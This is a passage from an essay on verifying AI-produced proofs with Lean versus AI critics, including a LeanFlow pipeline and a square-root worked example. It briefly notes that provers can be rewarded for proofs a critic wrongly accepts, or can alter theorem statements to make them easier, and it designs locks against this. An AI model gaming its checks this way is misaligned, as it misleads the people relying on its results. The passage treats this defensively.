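The case for accepting such proofs is that reading was never a very reliable way to check a proof. Anyone can rerun a Lean proof, and the result doesn't depend on the author's reputation or a referee's patience. Scientific American wrote that Lean certification of the Navier–Stokes result "all but guarantees its correctness". The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state using Mathlib's definitions, so specialists can examine what the 17 million lines prove without reading the proof. Other mathematicians can then use the theorem safely. In some uses, nobody needs the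 argument. John D. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), points to formal proofs that a set of security policies is consistent or that a contract written in software limits its owner's liability.

The objection is that mathematicians want more than a list of true statements. In September 2026, a declaration initiated by 25 Fields medallists called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A few weeks before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved, Bastounis and colleagues argued that although knowing the answer would be useful, people cared about the problem mainly because its proof might supply ideas for other subjects. They think it would be even worse if a wrong written proof were accepted because the same theorem had a Lean proof, since students and future AI models would learn from the wrong proof.

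Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician writing for Proofs and Prompts in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes theorems that Lean has checked, but calls this belief close to an appeal to authority. In Friedman's view, trying to refute a claim is part of how a person understands it. Someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle three times soon sees why it can't happen, and a certificate doesn't provide that experience.

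These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different questions. A formal proof that nobody has read can establish that a theorem is true, provided that people have read the statement and its definitions, but it does not explain the theorem or show that a written proof published alongside it is correct. Having a formal proof is also no reason to stop looking for a readable one, and the search is easier once people know that the theorem is true.

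### Choosing and combining the checks

A critic is the better first choice for drafts, for short-answer problems, and for arguments that nobody can state precisely enough for Lean. It can also assess a written explanation, which a formal checker cannot. Formalization is worth the effort when many later results will depend on a theorem, when a proof is too long for people to check, or when training rewards the prover for proofs that a critic wrongly accepts. Even then, a critic should usually come first, because finding a counterexample in a minute saves hours of trying to formalize a false claim.

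For an important result, the two can divide the work. Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues (2026), in *LeanFlow*, built a system that does this:

1. A model drafts the definitions and statements in Lean, with "sorry" in place of each proof.
2. A second model compares each draft with the source document and either approves it or sends it back.
3. The system locks the approved statements, so that the prover cannot make a theorem easier by changing it.
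4. The prover fills in the proofs one at a time.
5. Lean checks the whole project, and the system confirms that no "sorry" or unwanted axiom remains.

The critic's task in the second step is much smaller than checking a proof. It can look for missing conditions, contradictory assumptions, and nonstandard definitions, and test definitions on cases with known answers. Withholding the proof from the critic, as VeryTrace does when it extracts the conditions, removes one reason it might accept a change that suits the proof.

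For the square-root problem, the critic would compare the original question with a Lean statement that 9 is the greatest real x for which √(x + 7) = x − 5. Mathlib defines the square root of a negative number as 0, so the critic should check whether this convention adds any solutions. For x below −7, the equation becomes 0 = x − 5. Its only solution is 5, which is not below −7, so the convention adds no solutions and the statement is faithful. The same convention would matter for √x = x + 1, which has no real solution in ordinary mathematics but has the solution x = −1 in Lean.

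A critic can miss such a case, just as the models that checked Meta's textbooks missed many errors. A person who knows the subject should therefore read the main statement and every new definition it depends on. A critic or referee still has to check any written proof that accompanies the Lean version.
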